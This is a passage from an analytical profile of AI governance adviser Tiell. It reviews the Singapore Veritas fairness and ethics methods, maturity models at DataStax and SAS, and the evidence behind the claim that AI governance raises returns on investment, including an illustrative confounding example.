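| Ethics and accountability method | United Overseas Bank (UOB), AXA, Accenture | Customer marketing; insurance fraud detection |
| Transparency method | Standard Chartered, HSBC, Truera | Credit risk scoring; customer marketing |
| Toolkit, version one | Accenture and Bank of China, with support from four banks | Automates the fairness measurements |

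The ethics and accountability method is the closest to Tiell's other work. According to Accenture's *Creating groundbreaking guidelines for responsible AI* (2022), the method gives a firm a framework for setting out its ethical commitments, the concepts of justice behind them, and its principles. The firm then quantifies ethical practices that it would previously have only described. An insurer that uses a model to detect fraud might commit to protecting honest customers from false suspicion, decide that justice means equal treatment, and count how many honest claimants in each group the model flags.

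This order of steps closely resembles the one in the 2021 report, published six months earlier. Tiell may well have carried the approach from one project to the other, though neither Accenture nor the central bank mentions a link.

Like the spectrums, Veritas leaves the choice of values to the firm. Under the fairness method, each firm sets its own fairness objective, but it has to define it precisely enough for software to calculate the result. The bank would have to choose between equal accuracy and equal rates of wrongful refusal. Anyone who saw the calculation could then dispute the choice or the result, while a record of a good discussion is much harder to check. The toolkit covered only fairness at first, and version two, released in June 2023, added the other three principles, as Mondo Visione reported.

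### Tiell's part in Singapore's guidance

According to his Atlantic Council biography, Tiell "helped to build de facto public policy" with the central bank by "authoring new regulatory guidance" on all four FEAT subjects.

Tiell certainly took part in Veritas, since Accenture lists him among the seven members of its team, together with his colleague Ray Eitel-Porter. The claim of "authoring" is harder to support. The central bank's announcement credits firms, not individuals, and attributes the transparency method to a team that did not include Accenture. The original FEAT principles came from the central bank and its committee, and Gradient Institute does not list Accenture among the core members that wrote the first fairness method. Tiell most likely contributed to the ethics and accountability method as part of a large team, but the accounts from Accenture, Gradient Institute and the central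 bank do not show which passages he wrote.

"Regulatory guidance" is accurate if it means guidance that a regulator sponsored. But the methods were voluntary, and OECD's *Principles to Promote Fairness, Ethics, Accountability and Transparency* describes the FEAT principles as something for firms "to consider". "De facto public policy" is a fair description of what the central bank hoped for, since firms tend to take notice of their regulator's suggestions. UOB's *Data Ethics* provides some evidence that they did, describing a task force the bank set up to make its automated decisions comply with FEAT. But UOB was a founding member of Veritas and helped write the methods, so its example doesn't show how widely the methods spread among firms that weren't involved in writing them.

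Singapore has since moved towards firmer supervision. In March 2026 the central bank published an AI risk management toolkit written with 24 firms, and on October 7 it issued guidelines on what it expects of all financial institutions, according to Tan (2026) in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. The requirements on oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle in October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

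## AI governance as a source of growth: the advisory work at DataStax and SAS

Tiell's third position is that AI governance helps a business grow, because it lets the company adopt AI faster and earns customers' trust. This gives a commercial reason to govern AI to companies under less pressure than financial firms in Singapore, which now have a supervisor to satisfy.

### Digital trust as a selling point

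The argument dates from 2016, when Accenture Labs described digital trust as a way for a brand to stand out in a crowded market. Tiell's group wrote that a trusted company finds it easier to develop products, work with partners and enter new markets. One of its examples was Everledger, which keeps a permanent record of diamonds' certificates and sales to reduce fraud and the trade in conflict gems. Insurers and law enforcement agencies use the record to check stones, which suggests they trust it. But Everledger sells verification, so trust is its product, and it is less clear what a supermarket would gain from the same effort.

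The group also quoted Accenture's own survey of executives, without saying how many took part. In it, 83% agreed that trust is the cornerstone of the digital economy, and 81% agreed that the risks of mishandling data grow exponentially as data becomes more valuable.

Executives know their own worries, so these figures are fair evidence that data ethics concerned them in 2016 and that some might pay for advice, but they are poor evidence about customers, whose behaviour decides whether trust brings in sales. The 81% figure concerns losses that a company might avoid, not growth. In a less prominent result from the same survey, 94% of organisations had to meet ethical requirements for handling data that went beyond their own rules. That result is more useful because, if business partners set those requirements, which the paper doesn't specify, a company with weak controls could lose contracts.

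### The generative AI maturity model

In August 2023 Tiell applied the argument to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. His post for DataStax described a maturity model, which companies use to judge their progress and decide what to do next. Companies work through milestones along four "arcs" rather than numbered stages.

| Arc | What the company builds | Example |
|---|---|---|
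| Contextualisation | Ways to give AI models relevant data while preserving privacy | Vector search, which finds records by similarity of meaning |
| Architecture | Systems that can handle data in real time | Event streaming, which passes data on as it arrives |
| Culture and talent | Working practices for staff who use AI | More transparency and a rights-based approach |
| Trust | Governance, security, openness and a record of keeping commitments | A reputation that attracts new customers |

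Ethics enters mainly through the trust arc, which begins with governance and ends with new customers. Tiell wrote that governance makes trust possible but does not guarantee it, and that a company builds trust by acting on its commitments.

DataStax based the model on interviews with technology leaders, who often skipped milestones. Tiell saw nothing inherently wrong with skipping them on the contextualisation arc, where going back to them later would probably make earlier investments more useful. Order matters more on the trust arc, because a company that advertises its trustworthiness before it has any governance is misleading people. The model measures what a company has put in place, and Tiell's post gave no figures on whether companies further along earned more or caused less harm.

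In the recorded talk *AI Maturity Model*, Ferrero and Tiell presented the framework as a route from novice experiments to sophisticated uses. Bryan Kirschner, another DataStax vice president, described its most advanced stage in Vizard's interview *AI Leadership Insights*. He said that companies at this stage engage with regulators before they have to, and suggested that they ask what kind of regulation would favour their strategy. This is close to lobbying, and it fits the suspicion, reported by Taylor and Dencik, that firms use ethics to hold off regulation. Tiell may have had a different purpose in mind, since the words are Kirschner's.

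### The AI Governance Map

At SAS, Tiell's advisory group produced a similar tool for governance alone, the AI Governance Map, which SAS launched in May 2025. A customer completes an online assessment of its oversight, compliance, operations and culture. It then receives a report on how mature its governance is, a comparison with others in its industry, and a plan of recommended next steps. The group's advisory service starts with a short meeting about what governance means for the customer. The group then advises on strategy, adapts SAS's tools and puts the customer in touch with experts and peers.

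In the launch announcement, Tiell called AI governance "a driver of growth" and said it enables faster innovation. An example from his colleague Reggie Townsend shows how that might work. Within two hours, two SAS employees sent Townsend requests, one to use ChatGPT for planning customer accounts and the other to use the Chinese model DeepSeek for internal work. He said that at that rate he would see 40 uses in a month, according to ITPro's *Public trust has become the new currency for AI innovation*.

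A company without a policy has to argue about each request from the beginning, and employees who tire of waiting may go ahead without permission. If the company has already decided which data may go into outside tools and who can approve exceptions, it can answer simple requests the same day and keep its experts for the hard ones. This is the most convincing part of Tiell's case because it doesn't depend on how customers behave, though it does require most requests to be simple. A review that finds serious problems will and should slow a project down.

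A company could do better than its peers and still govern AI badly, because the research firm IDC found in SAS's *Data and AI Impact Report* (2025) that only about a quarter of organisations had a central group for AI governance. All four areas of the Map concern the company's own arrangements. Its questions may cover the people an AI system affects, but SAS doesn't list those people as a separate area, although Tiell's group had put them first among its principles in 2016.

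### Regulation, AI agents and the most capable models

SAS promoted Tiell's webinars along the same lines. For one in April 2026 with Camilla Austerberry of the consulting firm KPMG, it promised advice on speeding up an AI strategy, introducing new applications more simply and staying "ahead of regulation". The last promise makes a business case from his older point about slow legislation, since new rules disrupt a company less if it has built its controls early.

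For another webinar, with Kristi Boyd, a trustworthy AI specialist at SAS, the company stressed that everyone in an organisation has to look after AI and that software alone isn't enough. This is in line with Tiell's 2019 remark about culture change.

SAS has also addressed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. *SAS Launches AI Governance Tools to Tame Agentic AI in the Enterprise* (Robb, 2026) covers the company's new products for controlling them. In a separate statement, SAS published comments on agents and human judgment from five executives, who did not include Tiell. One of them, Townsend, said that human oversight can't be a "ceremonial checkpoint" at the end of an automated process.

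Searches under Tiell's name found no article or interview discussing agents at length, and no public statement by him on loss of control over advanced AI or on human extinction. The Atlantic Council lists governance, trust, data ethics, synthetic media and misinformation among the subjects he often speaks about. He also takes part in the OpenAI Forum, a discussion community run by the developer of ChatGPT, so he may have addressed the most capable models there or with clients. The lack of public statements does not show that he thinks the risks are small. But the governance he recommends is designed for ordinary corporate use, and an approval process helps little once a company can no longer see what its systems are doing or stop them.

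### Does governance raise returns?

The main evidence for the growth claim is the 2025 study that SAS commissioned from IDC, which surveyed 2,375 IT professionals and business managers worldwide. IDC scored organisations on a "Trustworthy AI Index", which covers data governance, compliance, explainability, risk management and responsible AI practices, and separately on the benefits they reported from AI. It then divided them into leaders and followers in trustworthy AI. Leaders were 1.6 times as likely to report a double or greater return on investment (ROI) from their AI projects, according to SAS's press release, *Study: Trust in GenAI surges globally despite gaps in AI safeguards*.

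The release doesn't give the underlying shares, so the ratio is hard to interpret. It would be 1.6 whether the shares of leaders and followers reporting such returns were 16% and 10% or 80% and 50%. The respondents also described both their organisation's practices and its returns, so an optimistic manager could have overstated both.

In IDC's averages for the 23 countries and regions in SAS's table, the correlation between trustworthy practices and reported impact is about 0.5, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Canada scored 3.52 out of 5 for trustworthy practices and 3.01 for impact, while South Africa scored 2.72 and 3.24. A higher average for trustworthy practices often doesn't come with a higher average for impact, though the relationship among individual companies may be stronger or weaker than the national averages suggest.

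Even if governance had no effect on returns, the two could also be correlated, because well-run or experienced companies may have both strong governance and high returns. IDC found that organisations more mature in AI invest more in responsible AI, and that newcomers rank cost savings third among their goals while the most experienced organisations rank them seventh. Cost savings brought the lowest return, $1.54 for each dollar invested, compared with $1.83 for improving customer experience. Experienced companies might therefore earn more because they choose better projects.

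The invented figures below, for 100 experienced companies and 100 newcomers, show how this could produce IDC's result. The first number in each cell is how many companies reported doubled returns.

| | Experienced | New to AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong governance | 36 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 40 of 100 |
| Weak governance | 9 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 25 of 100 |

Governance makes no difference within either group, since 45% of experienced companies and 20% of newcomers report doubled returns whether their governance is strong or weak. Yet companies with strong governance are 1.6 times as likely to report doubled returns overall (40% versus 25%), because most of them are experienced. To rule out experience as the explanation, IDC would have to compare companies with similar experience, and preferably follow them before and after they introduced governance.

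The causation could also be reversed, with profitable AI projects funding governance. Because the index includes data governance, better data might explain the higher returns without any contribution from ethical review.

In a second IDC study for SAS, published in September 2026, organisations with trustworthy AI practices were 15 times as likely to report strong returns, according to Geekzone's *AI market continues to mature in APAC, SAS report shows* (2026). Fewer than one in 20 "laggards" reported at least double the ROI. The leaders were a comparatively small group, so IDC probably compared the top of its scale with the bottom, which tends to give a larger ratio than a split into leaders and followers. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that governance became nearly ten times as valuable in a year. SAS (2026) went further than a survey allows in its German press release, writing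 that a project's chance of being profitable rises fifteenfold if a company takes such measures.

Work from outside SAS bears on the claim only indirectly. An MIT report estimated that 95% of AI projects will fail. According to a summary on SAS's blog, the main causes were a "learning gap" and poor integration into the business rather than the quality of the models. Governance might help with integration, since it requires a company to decide who is responsible for each system, but it can't fix a tool that doesn't fit the way people work.

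A 2025 survey by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, including 90% of those that had adopted AI, according to ITPro. If nearly all of a company's rivals have governance, having it will not set the company apart, though lacking it may put the company at a disadvantage. But much of this work may be shallow. In IDC's 2025 survey, only 2% of respondents put developing a governance framework among their organisation's top three priorities, so a company that did it well could still stand out.

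This evidence makes it plausible that governance speeds up adoption, but the surveys don't show that it raises returns. It may be easier to argue that governance helps avoid losses, because a company can count fines, lawsuits and withdrawn products.

### The adviser's interest

Tiell's employers have sold the kinds of services and products he recommends. Accenture sold advice, and DataStax sold products for vector search and event streaming, two milestones in the company's own maturity model. SAS offers governance software and Tiell's advisory service on the same web page, and the survey results help to sell them. *SAS tames AI chaos* (Bannier, 2026) cited the fifteenfold figure in its coverage of the October launch of AI Navigator, SAS's software for keeping an inventory of AI systems and checking them against policies.

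In Tiell's defence, he led AI work at nearly 50 organisations in 10 industries while at Accenture, according to SAS. He may have learned where projects stall and which controls staff ignore, and a survey of executives would probably miss both. But companies that hire a governance adviser already take governance seriously, so he has seen less of those that managed without it. His experience would be stronger evidence if he or SAS published results from clients before and after they changed their governance, including the cases where nothing improved.

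Even with better evidence, the commercial argument would not be sufficient. Customers can punish a company only for harms they notice and care about, and the people harmed may not be customers. In the pothole case, the residents whose streets went unrepaired didn't use the smartphone app, so they couldn't protest by deleting it. In 2022 Tiell and Pesce Ares ranked minimising harm above maximising value. That ranking matters most when governance costs more than it earns, because a company that adopted governance only for growth would then have no reason to keep it.
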